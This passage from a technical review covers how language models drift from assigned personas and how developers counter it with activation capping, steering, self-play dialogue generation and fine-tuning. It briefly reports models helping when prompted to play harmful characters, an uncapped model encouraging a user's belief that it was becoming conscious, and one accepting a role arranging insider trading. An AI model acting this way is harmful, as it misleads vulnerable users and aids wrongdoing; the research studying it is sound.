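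Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% when prompts asked the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. It did not lower scores on four tests of ability. The only evidence on long conversations comes from a few case studies, in which the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping switched on. In one, the uncapped Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that the model was becoming conscious, while the capped version responded more cautiously. Because the user's messages were fixed, a replay cannot show how the conversation would have gone if the user had reacted to the new replies.

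Lu and colleagues saw the most drift in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, and they also looked at which user messages preceded it. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience and requests for a particular literary voice all moved the models away from the assistant persona. Technical questions, editing and practical advice kept them close to it. *ContextEcho* did find drift in coding sessions, but it interrupted the coding to ask about the model itself, whereas Lu and colleagues measured activations during coding replies.

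*ContextEcho* also tried steering Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis. The activations moved back towards the assistant, but the judge's scores got slightly worse, so a developer has to check the replies as well as the activations. Because the experiment steered only one layer, it does not show that capping would fail.

Capping stabilises only the default assistant, and it could make other profiles, such as the depressed patient, harder to maintain. In one case study, a capped Qwen still accepted the role of a broker who arranges insider trading, but steered the user towards legal alternatives. This is safer, but a researcher who needed a convincing dishonest broker would count it as drift.

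### Steering towards another profile

To steer towards another persona, a developer needs a vector for it. *SYNC* (2026) describes two ways to get one. The first takes pairs of replies to the same prompts, one showing the persona and one not, and averages the difference in their activations. The second learns the vector by optimisation while the model's weights stay fixed, but this requires a separate training run for each persona.

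Steering can outlast a prompt in at least some cases. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B would keep bringing a given concept into its replies over 20 rounds. With a system prompt, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 91% to 71%. With the paper's steering method, which filters out features shared with other concepts, it fell from 93% to 80%. With ordinary average-difference steering, it fell from 36% to 10% as the model began to repeat itself. The test covered five concepts, which are much simpler than a persona, and the model got no reminders of the system prompt.

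*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) steered models towards one of two values, honesty or compassion, while the system prompt told them to behave badly. Steering restored honesty in 5-turn conversations and compassion in 10-turn ones. Two of the steering methods, like capping, changed activations only when they fell below a threshold. Those two methods caused less repetition than constant steering, which also made replies less coherent over the compassion conversations.

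A full profile is harder to steer toward because it combines several traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard method could not extract a usable direction for some traits, and that pairs of steerable traits could interfere with each other. Facts are probably even harder to maintain through steering. A vector might make Marta's sentences drier, but it is unlikely to keep the model consistent about her being in Porto. For a detailed persona, steering is therefore better used to supplement the prompt than to replace it.

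### When to train

Before training, a developer should set the lowest acceptable score for the longest conversation the model will need to handle. The developer should then test the existing model with a good system prompt, then with the full profile repeated before every reply, and with steering if the model's internals are accessible. Training is worth its cost if none of these methods reaches the required score, or if the cheapest one that does would cost more than training over the time the model is in use.

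The second condition is a simple calculation. If training costs $F$, and each reply costs $c_r$ with the remedy and $c_t$ with the trained model, training pays for itself after

$N = \frac{F}{c_r - c_t}$

replies, provided that $c_r$ is larger. Suppose that repeating a 500-token profile adds $0.0005 to each reply, and that training costs $2,000 and removes the need for it. Training then breaks even after 4 million replies. A research group running a few thousand simulated interviews should keep the reminders if they work well enough. A monitoring model and several judges would cost much more per reply, so training would pay off sooner. The figure for $F$ should include the cost of generating data, checking the result and repeating the work when the underlying model is replaced.

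A training paper should test at least the original model and the trained model, each with the system prompt alone and with the profile repeated before every reply as a reminder. If the trained model without reminders beats the original with them, training can replace the reminders. If it beats the original only when both have reminders, training adds something but the reminders are still needed. All four tests should use the same profiles, user messages, judges and conversation lengths, and should measure responsiveness as well as consistency.

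Percentages from separate papers cannot replace this comparison, because they can measure different things. Leins and colleagues slowed the decline in a model's ADHD score by 35% by repeating the profile on a fixed schedule. They cite a reduction of more than 55% from the reinforcement learning of Abdulhai and colleagues, but that is a reduction in how often a model was inconsistent.

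## Generating long dialogues by self-play

To train a model to stay in character for 100 turns, a developer needs conversations of roughly that length in which a speaker with a known profile stays consistent with it. Few real conversations meet these requirements. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that privacy and consent make it hard to collect and release what people write to chatbots. Paying people to hold long conversations is slow and expensive. *DialogueForge* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used real chatbot conversations as starting points, with 413 from one public collection and 1,002 from another.

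Real speakers also have no written profile. A developer can infer one from what they say, as *AnthroDial* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did with players' conversations from a game company and with public Chinese dialogues. But an inferred profile cannot be used to check whether the original speaker drifted, because it was built from everything the speaker said. *AnthroDial* used these profiles only as starting points for artificial dialogues.

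Most developers therefore use *self-play*, in which models play both speakers. The model on the human side is called a *user simulator*. Because the developer chooses the profile in advance, they can check any line against it. Character training can also use self-play, as in Open Character Training, where a model converses with a copy of itself.

The fullest account of self-play at commercial scale comes from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, which described in 2026 how it built M2-her, a role-play model for its companion apps Talkie and Xingye.

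### Sampling profiles and scenarios

Self-play starts with two speakers and a reason for them to talk. In *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), the first speaker is a client who wants to discuss a problem. The system randomly picks the client's age, occupation, city, emotional state and manner, along with one of 44 subjects. A model called the persona validator rejects combinations that make no sense, such as an 18-year-old student who needs help planning a retirement pension, and the system draws again. Another model turns the accepted fields into a short description that begins "You are".

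The validator can also reject realistic profiles. Its prompt gives an 18-year-old asking about care for the elderly as an example of an implausible persona, although some 18-year-olds look after a grandparent. A developer should read a sample of the rejected profiles, or the data may contain only stereotypes.

Liu and colleagues' system sometimes generates two profiles to fit a rare type of scenario, and sometimes generates a new scenario for a rarely used pair of profiles. It limits reuse so that a few profiles or scenarios don't dominate. The resulting data was still uneven. In the everyday chat portion, 21% of the training examples concerned shared interests and only 1.5% concerned developing relationships.

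MiniMax samples character and user prompts from a library, spreading the sampling so that popular story types are not overrepresented. It adds a setting and plot to prompts that have too little detail.

The simulated user should not show the whole profile in every message. Ma and colleagues hide some of the user's traits at random and rewrite only half of the opening requests in the user's personal style. They argue that real users mix plain requests with ones that reveal a preference. A separate model adds noise such as spelling mistakes.

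### Keeping the two speakers apart

Each speaker needs its own system prompt and its own version of the conversation. Chat models are trained on text with fixed labels for the user and the assistant, and they write the assistant's part. Suppose Marta, the widow from Porto, is talking to her friend Rui. The transcript sent to the model playing Marta should label her lines as the assistant's and Rui's as the user's. For the model playing Rui, the labels must be swapped. If the software sends both models the same labelled transcript, one of them will get its partner's lines labelled as the assistant's.

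Luo and Laban avoid this by storing each message as a pair $(s_k, c_k)$, where $s_k$ is the speaker and $c_k$ the text. Before speaker $i$ replies, the software relabels the whole history:

$\phi_i(s_k) = \text{SELF}$ if $s_k = i$, and $\text{PARTNER}$ otherwise.

The words and their order stay the same. Luo and Laban call this *egocentric context projection*.

They print a conversation that shows what can happen without it. The client begins by saying that financial planning feels overwhelming. In the next message the client asks the adviser, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" By turn 13 the client is offering the adviser emotional support. The roles have swapped, although each message looks reasonable on its own. A check that looks only for contradictions of the profile could easily pass every message.

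Luo and Laban count this as *echoing*, in which a speaker takes on the partner's role, outlook or way of talking. With the standard transcript, human annotators found at least one echoing message in the following shares of conversations.

| Model playing the client | GPT-4o-mini as partner | DeepSeek-V3.2 as partner | Qwen-Plus as partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
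| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

Relabelling greatly reduced echoing by either measure. The annotators found none in any of the nine pairings, while a model judge still flagged between 3% and 24% of the relabelled conversations. Either the judge raised many false alarms or the annotators missed subtler cases.

The partner's prompt may have made the original problem worse, because telling the partner to avoid structured advice and not to be too supportive left part of the adviser's role unfilled. Luo and Laban also suggest that post-training gives models a lot of practice at being helpful and very little at being the person who needs help, which relabelling does not change.

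It also did much less for drift than for echoing. Luo and Laban asked the client about its values, its way of coping with stress and its motivation, once before the conversation and again at intervals. They converted each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured drift as

$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\left(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\right)$

where $A^{(0)}$ is the first answer, $A^{(t)}$ the answer at turn $t$ and $E$ the embedding. The score is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and can reach 2. In conversations of up to 20 messages, relabelling lowered it by between 0.006 and 0.042. The largest reduction was in GPT-4o-mini's answers about coping, and there was no reliable change in DeepSeek's answers about motivation. Like other tests that question the model about its profile, this one can miss a client who describes itself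 correctly and then behaves like an adviser.

Liu and colleagues tried the same relabelling with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.64 to 0.71 in everyday chat but fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in long in-character conversations. Any conversation with a serious fault, such as an exact repetition or badly formatted output, scores 0, so these figures measure more than persona. But they suggest that separating the speakers is not enough to produce good long dialogues.

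### Planning, writing and repairing

MiniMax fine-tunes a pool of expert models on text in different styles and uses them to play both the character and the user. A planning module guides the direction and emotional tone of the conversation. The system generates several candidates and filters out the weak ones (*best-of-N sampling*). At intervals, a model judge checks for surface errors, faulty logic and repetition, and rewrites any segment that has drifted. The next round starts from the rewritten segment.

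Continuing from the rewritten text is important because models tend to imitate their own earlier turns. Suppose Marta, who is supposed to live alone, mentions a flatmate at turn 34. If the line stays in the history, the model may well still be writing about the flatmate at turn 40. If the judge changes "my flatmate" to "my sister", the model continues from a history in which Marta still lives alone. If Rui has already asked about the flatmate, the judge has to rewrite his reply too.

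Long conversations also need new events to keep them moving. MiniMax gives the user side its own planning agent, which assesses the state of the story and introduces these events. In a conversation about his business plan, Rui might reveal at turn 50 that he has already borrowed the money. This tests Marta's honesty in a new situation, whereas 50 more turns about the original plan would probably be repetitive. MiniMax also allows either speaker to send several messages in a row, so the model does not learn that every message gets exactly one reply.

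Liu and colleagues check both speakers before they accept a dialogue. Each speaker must reach one minimum score for individual messages and another for the whole conversation, and a repaired dialogue must pass the checks again. Checking both makes sense even when only one side is used for training, because the other side's mistakes are part of the text it responds to.

Their system stops using a combination of people and scenario after it produces too many rejected dialogues. That saves money, but it may remove the situations in which staying in character is hardest for models. A developer could instead send these combinations to a stronger model or a human writer.

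The finished data contains 7,774 training examples for everyday chat, 430 for conversations between players of a game and 22,645 for long conversations in character. Each example is one decision about what to write and when to send it, so the number of dialogues is much smaller. Fine-tuning on this data raised Qwen3.5-9B's score in long conversations from 0.21 to 0.73. The same criteria were used to select the data and score the result, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to satisfy those particular criteria.

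### How errors accumulate

A low error rate per turn can still ruin most long dialogues. If each turn has an independent probability $e$ of containing a serious error, the share of dialogues with no error after $n$ turns is

$(1-e)^n$

| Error rate per turn | No error in 20 turns | No error in 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| 2% | 66.8% | 13.3% |
| 5% | 35.8% | 0.6% |

If each turn has a 2% chance of containing an error, a developer who checks only finished dialogues and discards the faulty ones must generate about 754 turns for every clean dialogue of 100 turns. Checking every ten turns and regenerating only the faulty segments reduces this to about 122. The error rate is invented and the calculation assumes a perfect checker, but it shows why repair during generation becomes more useful as dialogues get longer.

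Best-of-N sampling lowers the error rate per turn. With two independent candidates and a selector that always picks the better one, a 2% rate would fall to 0.04%, and 96% of 100-turn dialogues would be clean. The real benefit will be smaller because both candidates continue the same history. If that history already makes Marta likely to sound like an assistant, both candidates may sound like one.

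Real judges also miss errors. Luo and Laban's judge caught 86% of the echoing conversations that annotators had identified with the standard transcript. Suppose a judge catches the same share of faulty dialogues and never rejects a clean one. Out of 1,000 dialogues of 100 turns with a 2% error rate per turn, 133 would be clean and 867 faulty, and about 121 of the faulty ones would pass. Nearly half of the accepted dialogues would then contain an error. For dialogues of 20 turns, the share would be between 6% and 7%. A long dialogue with several errors should be easier to catch, but the judge also has more text to read.

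The error rate probably rises during a conversation. MiniMax found that most of the models it tested deteriorated after turn 20, so a developer who extrapolates from short trials will underestimate the error rate in long conversations. Developers need to measure it at turn 80 as well as at turn 10.

### Ending the conversation

A fixed length is simple, but it can cut a conversation off midway or prolong it after the speakers have nothing left to discuss. Luo and Laban use a termination detector, a model that starts checking the latest few messages after a set number of turns. It ends the conversation only if the client's last message clearly closes the matter, for example with "that helps", and contains no question, and the recent messages raise no new problem. If the detector never ends the conversation, it stops after 25 messages from each speaker.

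This rule suits polite advice-seekers, but a blunt or angry client might leave without saying thank you, and the detector would then let the conversation run to the limit.

Liu and colleagues let each speaker prepare a message and decide whether to send, revise, postpone or drop it. The conversation ends when neither speaker has anything left to send. For training data, they added a minimum length and restricted early endings. A developer who sets these limits should check that the trained model can still finish a conversation, since the data will contain few short ones.

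### MiniMax's 100-turn benchmark

MiniMax tested M2-her on Role-Play Bench, a benchmark the company designed and ran itself. For each of 100 Chinese and 100 English character settings, models played both speakers in three 100-turn conversations. An evaluation model scored only the character's side. It checked mainly for errors, because MiniMax considers it much easier to agree that a reply is wrong than that it is excellent.

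M2-her came first overall and in the Worlds category, which covers language errors, logic and knowledge of the setting, including whether the model confuses characters. MiniMax also reports strong results on User Preferences, which penalises a model for ignoring the user or writing the user's lines. The company says M2-her maintained its quality and kept its replies to a suitable length through all 100 turns.

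M2-her came fifth in Stories, the category that includes breaks in character, so its first place overall is weak evidence that it is the best at keeping a persona. Stories also covers repetitive phrasing, stagnant plots and coherence, so a low score there could equally come from a dull plot.

We also can't tell from the ranking how much the self-play data helped. MiniMax trained the model on that data and then on signals from its users, such as requests for a different reply, but it gives no results for a model trained with only one of the two stages. The benchmark conversations are also generated by self-play, so the benchmark doesn't measure how M2-her would compare with other models in 100 turns with a person.

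### Writing the user's questions first

In *ConsistentChat*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) plan much more of the dialogue in advance. They define nine kinds of conversation, such as problem solving and emotional support, and give each one or more typical courses, for example from diagnosing a problem to improving a solution. A model receives a topic and a course and writes a *skeleton*, the full list of the user's questions, usually six to eight, before any answers exist. A second request then produces all the answers at once, with the later questions already visible.

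The resulting dataset has about 15,000 dialogues and 224,392 utterances, or roughly 15 per dialogue. Because the questions are fixed, the conversation stays on topic and the speakers cannot cause each other to drop their roles. But the user also cannot react to the answers, so even if the third answer solves the problem, the fourth question still follows. A model trained on such data gets little practice with users who misunderstand, object or change course in response to what it has just written.

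Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on this data and, for comparison, on four existing conversation datasets. Two model judges scored the replies from 1 to 10 for consistency, and the table shows the averages.

| Base model | ConsistentChat | Best other dataset | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.32 | 7.10 | 3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.93 | 6.67 | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.65 | 6.34 | 5% |

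The paper's main claim is that consistency improves by 20 to 30%. That fits the comparison with the weakest of the four datasets, where the gains are 20 to 26%. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard chat version of the same Qwen model, scored 7.63 on these tests without this training.

The judges scored flow, coherence and staying on the main topic, not whether the model kept to a profile. In one example from the paper, a merchant has just sent his wife away so he can "finish off this cat". The model trained on ConsistentChat then has him reply that he will stick to the task at hand and that the cats can wait. This reply received 9 out of 10 for staying close to the context.

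Chen and colleagues also tested each new reply after a history of reference replies instead of the model's own, so that one mistake would not affect the scores of later turns. But accumulated mistakes are a large part of drift, so these results are weak evidence of whether the trained models would drift less.

### Dialogues that become too similar

Sampling varied profiles does not guarantee varied dialogues. When Ko and Geiping had models debate copies of themselves, each model settled into a characteristic style that was recognisable across 20 controversial subjects. Claude Haiku, for example, kept commenting on the conversation itself. These styles also emerged when the researchers assigned no sides and when they repeated some of the debates. If one model generates a whole dataset, personas as different as a grieving widow and a football coach may both end up with that model's habits.

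Assigned opinions could fade as well. After each turn, the researchers had the models fill in a questionnaire about their position. In debates between different models, those from the Gemini, GPT and Qwen families tended to move towards neutral, whichever side they had been assigned. Some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it. Grok kept a strong position throughout. Such drift is a serious fault in dialogues about values, because a character whose profile includes a firm conviction would gradually stop holding it.

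Conversations can also converge on the same subjects when nothing directs them. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 report by Anthropic on conversations between copies of its model Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of them, the models moved from philosophy to thanking each other and finally to exchanging symbols. A planner that keeps introducing events should make this much less likely.

Using different models for the two speakers helps only partly. In Ko and Geiping's mixed pairs, the two models' final messages were on average 24% closer together than those the same models wrote in self-play, and 68% closer for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. A strong partner can therefore spread its style to the other speaker's messages. MiniMax's pool of models with different styles is a reasonable precaution, but a single judge that rewrites all the dialogues could make them similar again.

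Luo and Laban tested whether their personas remained distinct by matching each conversation to the one in which the client's words were most similar. When GPT-4o-mini played both speakers, the matched conversations had the same persona 96% of the time. With DeepSeek as the partner, they did 50% of the time. The rate expected by chance was 2%. Each persona also had its own subject to discuss, so some of these matches may reflect the subject more than the personality.

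Simulated users have a recognisable style. Zhu and colleagues had a judge look for signs that a model had written the human side of a conversation. In one example, the judge picked out a message because its questions were too complete and too neatly organised. The simulated conversations became less convincing as they grew longer, and the longest had only 12 turns.

Even when every dialogue in a dataset looks fine, the mix of users can be wrong, and a model trained on too narrow a range of dialogues may give less varied replies. Liu, Khaziev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Personas*, point out that a generator may produce too many curious users who explore a subject and too few who want a quick answer. They label 12 kinds of user behaviour in real and artificial conversations and compare how often each label occurs. Their method groups the users in a reference dataset by behaviour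 and generates users from each group in the same proportions. The average difference between the real and artificial distributions, on a score where 0 means they match, was 0.177, compared with 0.234 for the best existing method. The existing methods had no information about the reference proportions, so much of the gain may come from having that information. A developer with any real usage data therefore has good reason to count these behaviours before generating dialogues.

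### When the generator drifts

The model that writes the training dialogues can have the same weakness the training is meant to remove. If Marta sounds like a helpful assistant by turn 60 in most of the dialogues, a model trained on them will learn to make that change at about the same point. Average scores for whole dialogues can hide this, because the early turns are good. Scoring the first and last 20 turns separately would reveal it.

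Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that inconsistent training data does harm. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on three sets of about 10,000 conversations each from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chats. The model scored 5.33 for consistency after training on inconsistent conversations, 6.55 after a random selection and 6.70 after consistent ones. Compared with random selection, training on the least consistent conversations lowered the score substantially, while training on the most consistent ones raised it only slightly.

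The inconsistent conversations were probably worse in other ways too. The model trained on them scored lower on single-turn tasks, at 6.60 compared with 7.61 for the random selection, and drift cannot explain that. A cleaner experiment would insert breaks of character into half of a set of good dialogues and leave everything else the same.

A developer can keep drift out of the data by cutting off each dialogue at the first break from the persona or values that the judge cannot repair. But this leaves fewer examples of late turns, which the model most needs to learn from, so it may be worth paying for a stronger generator or human editing for only the second half of each conversation.

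## Supervised fine-tuning on long dialogues

Supervised fine-tuning on dialogues trains a model to reproduce one speaker's lines. For example, a developer might use a conversation between Marta and Rui to train a model to write as Marta, at turn 80 as well as at turn 2. The result depends on which words the model is trained to reproduce and what text is in its context when it generates them.

### What the model learns to predict

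At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* is large when it gave little probability to the token that actually follows, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. A *mask* $m_j$ determines which tokens count:

$L = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$

Here $x_j$ is the token at position $j$ and $x_{<j}$ is all the tokens before it. Suppose Marta's line contains the word "beans". If the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the word adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. A token with a mask of 0 adds nothing to the loss but remains in the model's context.

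The usual mask is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for the rest, as in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open training data for chat models. The model then receives the profile and Rui's lines as context but isn't trained to write them. This works only if the data labels Marta's lines as the assistant's and the developer turns the mask on. The mask is off by default in TRL, a common training library, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

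A stricter mask trains the model only on the last line of each example. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini, 2026) compared this mask with no mask. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on film dialogues, each with short biographies of the two characters, and had it generate new eight-turn conversations. A model judge then tried to pick the right character from three biographies. The researchers also counted the dialogues in which a character's lines shared at least one rare word with its biography, as a sign of copying.

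| Source of the dialogue | Correct identifications (%) | Dialogues with a shared rare word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 91.4 | 5.8 |
| Untrained model | 95.3 | 42.3 |
| Trained with loss on all tokens | 84.0 | 2.9 |
| Trained with loss on the last line only | 83.1 | 2.7 |

Training changed the model's behaviour much more than the choice of mask did. The untrained model was the easiest to identify, largely because it quoted its biography. A judge of prompt-to-line consistency would probably give such quoting a high score too, so a developer should check for copying before treating a fall in consistency after fine-tuning as a failure.

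*Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) found slightly lower scores with the prompt masked, 38.7 compared with 39.4. Masking is a sensible default, but there is little evidence that it protects a persona. Its main advantage is that a developer can keep a faulty line in the history without training the model to produce it, by setting that line's loss to 0. *ReSURE* (2025) automates something similar by adjusting how much unreliable turns contribute to the loss during training.

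### Whole dialogues or separate turns

A dialogue with 50 lines by Marta can be kept as one training example or split into 50. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2024), in *Instruct Once, Chat Consistently in Multiple Rounds*, object to splitting because the resulting examples are not independent of each other. But splitting removes no information if each example keeps the full history, because the model still predicts every line from the same text and the losses add up to the same total.

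Splitting a dialogue into separate examples greatly increases the computation needed to keep the full history. If each of 100 turns has 40 tokens, the model reads 4,000 tokens when it processes the dialogue once. With a separate example for each of Marta's lines, it rereads the early turns many times and processes 102,000 tokens in total. A developer may be tempted to keep only the last few turns. The example for turn 80 then no longer contains turn 2, where Marta mentioned her sister, so the model gets no practice at using distant facts. If the cut also removes the system prompt, the model learns to infer the persona from the latest lines, which tends to preserve any drift they contain.

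Wang and colleagues did not directly test splitting dialogues, because the ordinary fine-tuning in their experiments already used whole ones. The case against splitting is therefore based mainly on reasoning.

Whole-dialogue training needs an adjustment for models that write out their reasoning before they reply. As *One-Pass to Reason* (2025) explains, chat software usually discards this reasoning after the reply. The reasoning should therefore be in the model's context when it learns to write that reply, but not when it learns to write later ones. A single plain copy of the dialogue cannot meet both conditions, so the paper duplicates some tokens and restricts which of them the model can attend to.

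### Ghost Attention

An early attempt to train against drift came from Meta. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, noticed that their chat models forgot an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" after a few turns. Their remedy, *Ghost Attention*, uses reminders to produce the training data and then removes them:

1. Take an existing dialogue and attach the instruction to every user message.
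2. Have the latest version of the chat model generate from this text.
3. Delete the instruction from every user message except the first.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result, with loss only on the last reply.

With three user messages, the data changes as follows.

| Round | User's message during generation | User's message during training | Loss on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Act as Napoleon. Where should I go on holiday?" | "Act as Napoleon. Where should I go on holiday?" | No |
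| 2 | "Act as Napoleon. What should I pack?" | "What should I pack?" | No |
| 3 | "Act as Napoleon. How do I get there?" | "How do I get there?" | Yes |

The model wrote the third reply in character because it had just read the instruction. During training, it has to produce the same reply with the instruction two rounds back, so it learns to behave as if someone had just repeated the instruction.

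Touvron and colleagues set the loss on earlier turns to 0 because the replies in those turns might not match the instruction. It is unclear from their description whether those replies come from the original dialogue or were newly generated. If they come from the original, the model is trained to answer as Napoleon after two replies in an ordinary assistant's voice, so it also learns to return to a role.

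The training instructions covered hobbies, languages and public figures, in random combinations. Half the time the researchers shortened the wording, for example to "Figure: Napoleon".

They report that the method keeps a model consistent for more than 20 turns (each a user message and its reply), until the context window is full. Their evidence is a small table from a human evaluation of how often the model could still state what the first message had told it.

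| Round | Without Ghost Attention | With Ghost Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

The test stopped at round 20, covered only hobbies and public figures, and used conversations of under 4,048 tokens. The researchers do not report how many conversations they used. The evaluators asked direct questions such as "What is your name?", so a model could pass while answering everything else like an ordinary assistant. The paper gives only single examples for other kinds of instruction, such as replying only in haiku. The researchers also did not compare the trained model with the original model given a reminder in every message, which would have shown how much of the reminders' benefit the training kept.

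Meta applied Ghost Attention after the third of five rounds of RLHF, so the released chat models probably include it. But when Li and colleagues later tested LLaMA2-chat-70B with a wider range of system prompts, it drifted within eight rounds of conversation.

### Separate adapters for the two speakers

Wang and colleagues blame inconsistency partly on training one set of weights on a mixture of two speakers' text. Their method, *MIDI-Tuning*, gives each speaker an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original model stays frozen. One adapter learns the character's lines from the profile and the conversation. The other learns the user's lines from the conversation alone. Training minimises a combined loss:

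$L = L_{\text{character}} + \beta L_{\text{user}}$

where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the user's lines count. The two adapters process the dialogue in alternation, and each reuses the stored internal results of earlier rounds, so neither loses sight of what the other speaker wrote.

The main test used LIGHT, a collection of role-play dialogues of about 13 messages each between characters such as wizards and peasants. A classifier estimated the probability that each new reply was consistent with the character and the conversation. The table shows the averages for settings and characters that did not appear in training.

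| Model (7 billion parameters) | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | MIDI-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.390 | 0.445 | 0.559 |
| LLaMA 2-Chat | 0.496 | 0.570 | 0.620 |
| Mistral | 0.548 | 0.605 | 0.621 |
| Vicuna | 0.614 | 0.646 | 0.664 |

The gain over ordinary fine-tuning was large for LLaMA, which had no earlier chat training, but only 0.018 for Vicuna, which had a lot. A developer who starts from a modern chat model should expect a gain closer to Vicuna's. The classifier may also be biased towards the method, because its examples of inconsistent replies included lines by the other speaker, and the two adapters are designed to keep the speakers apart.

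For LLaMA and Vicuna, consistency also fell more slowly over the rounds with MIDI-Tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning. But memory limited the dialogues to ten rounds, and the software cut the earliest messages from longer ones. Scaling the method to 100 turns would be hard, because it has to process the rounds one after another and uses more memory with each one.

### Pulling the persona back at each turn

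Fine-tuning on many personas can make each of them more typical. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a climate activist who supports nuclear energy. A model may drop this unusual opinion because most activists in its training data would disagree with it. The paper's method, QuirkyMind, is meant to preserve such opinions.

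It represents the persona in two ways, which the paper calls streams. One is the text of the backstory and the current question. The other is an embedding of that text, which a small network converts into *soft tokens*, lists of numbers that the language model processes as though they were words. The text preserves details, while the embedding provides a summary that depends less on wording. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout training.

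Training then runs through a simulated conversation of several questions and alternates between two tasks. In one, the model practises writing the persona's answer, with the usual loss. In the other, a *contrastive loss* compares the model's internal state with the possible answers:

$L_t = -\log \frac{\exp(s(r_t))}{\sum_{r'} \exp(s(r'))}, \qquad s(r) = \frac{\cos(z_t, E(r))}{\tau}$

The vector $z_t$ represents the persona state at turn $t$, taken from the model's activations. $E(r)$ is the embedding of an answer $r$, $r_t$ is the answer this persona gives, and the sum covers all the available answers. A higher cosine means a closer match, and a smaller $\tau$ magnifies the differences. The loss is low when the persona state is closer to the right answer than to the wrong ones, and high when it has moved towards a wrong one.

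Suppose the question is how often Marta eats meat, the correct answer is "never", and $\tau$ is 0.1. If the cosines are 0.6 for "never", 0.4 for "sometimes" and 0.2 for "often", the loss is 0.14. If the cosines for "never" and "sometimes" are swapped, the loss rises to 2.14, and training pushes the state back towards "never". This correction happens only during training, when the right answer is known, so in a real conversation the model has to rely on what it has learnt.

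Chu and colleagues tested the method on personas built from a US opinion survey, with seven topics and 12 questions on each. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 28.8% accuracy with a prompt alone and 40.7% after the full multi-turn training. Leaving out the contrastive loss reduced accuracy on politics from 48.4% to 13.8%, but on science only from 33.1% to 31.8%.

The politics figure is suspect. Three models all scored exactly 13.8% from a prompt alone. With one turn of context, two of them averaged 30.5% with a standard deviation of 23.6, which is what one run at 13.8% and another at 47.2% would produce. The models may have been giving nearly every persona the same answers, and the training may have changed those answers. That would raise accuracy without making the personas more distinct.

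On PersonaChat, where most personas are unsurprising, ordinary fine-tuning with an adapter reached 99.9% accuracy and QuirkyMind 97.6%, although QuirkyMind's open-ended answers were more varied. QuirkyMind is therefore mainly of interest for profiles with unusual combinations of traits. Both accuracy tests have the model choose between fixed answers, so they cannot show whether Marta would keep her opinions through a long conversation. The researchers warn that a single persona state may be too limited for a complicated character in long interactions.

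### TurnWise and the cost to other skills

Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, measured how training on multi-turn data affects an ordinary assistant. They took real single requests and had GPT-4.1 write related or reworded requests to go before each one, producing conversations with two to eight user messages. Because these requests do not depend on the replies, the conversations are cheap to produce and cannot drift off topic.

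Their benchmark has a model answer the same request twice, once alone and once at the end of a conversation, and a judge picks the better answer. If the conversation does no harm, the second answer should win about half the time. The table gives the second answer's win rate for Olmo 3 7B, an open model. It also gives the model's scores on two single-request benchmarks, IFEval for following checkable instructions and MMLU for knowledge.

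| Training | Win rate (%) | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original supervised model | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| The same, plus 10,000 synthetic conversations | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| Preference tuning without multi-turn data | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| Preference tuning with 20,000 synthetic conversations | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the win rate by 12.8 points but lowered the score on each of the other tests by about 5 points. Preference tuning raised the win rate by 9.2 points without a similar drop on the other tests. Graf and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning depends more on the quality of the model that wrote the replies, and they recommend using preference tuning or generating the replies with a stronger model.

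A difference in training data could also explain part of the result. The supervised runs continued training on the new conversations, while preference tuning mixed them into the full set of existing preference data, which may have helped preserve older skills. A developer using supervised fine-tuning should try mixing ordinary single-turn examples into the persona dialogues, and should run tests like IFEval and MMLU before and after training.

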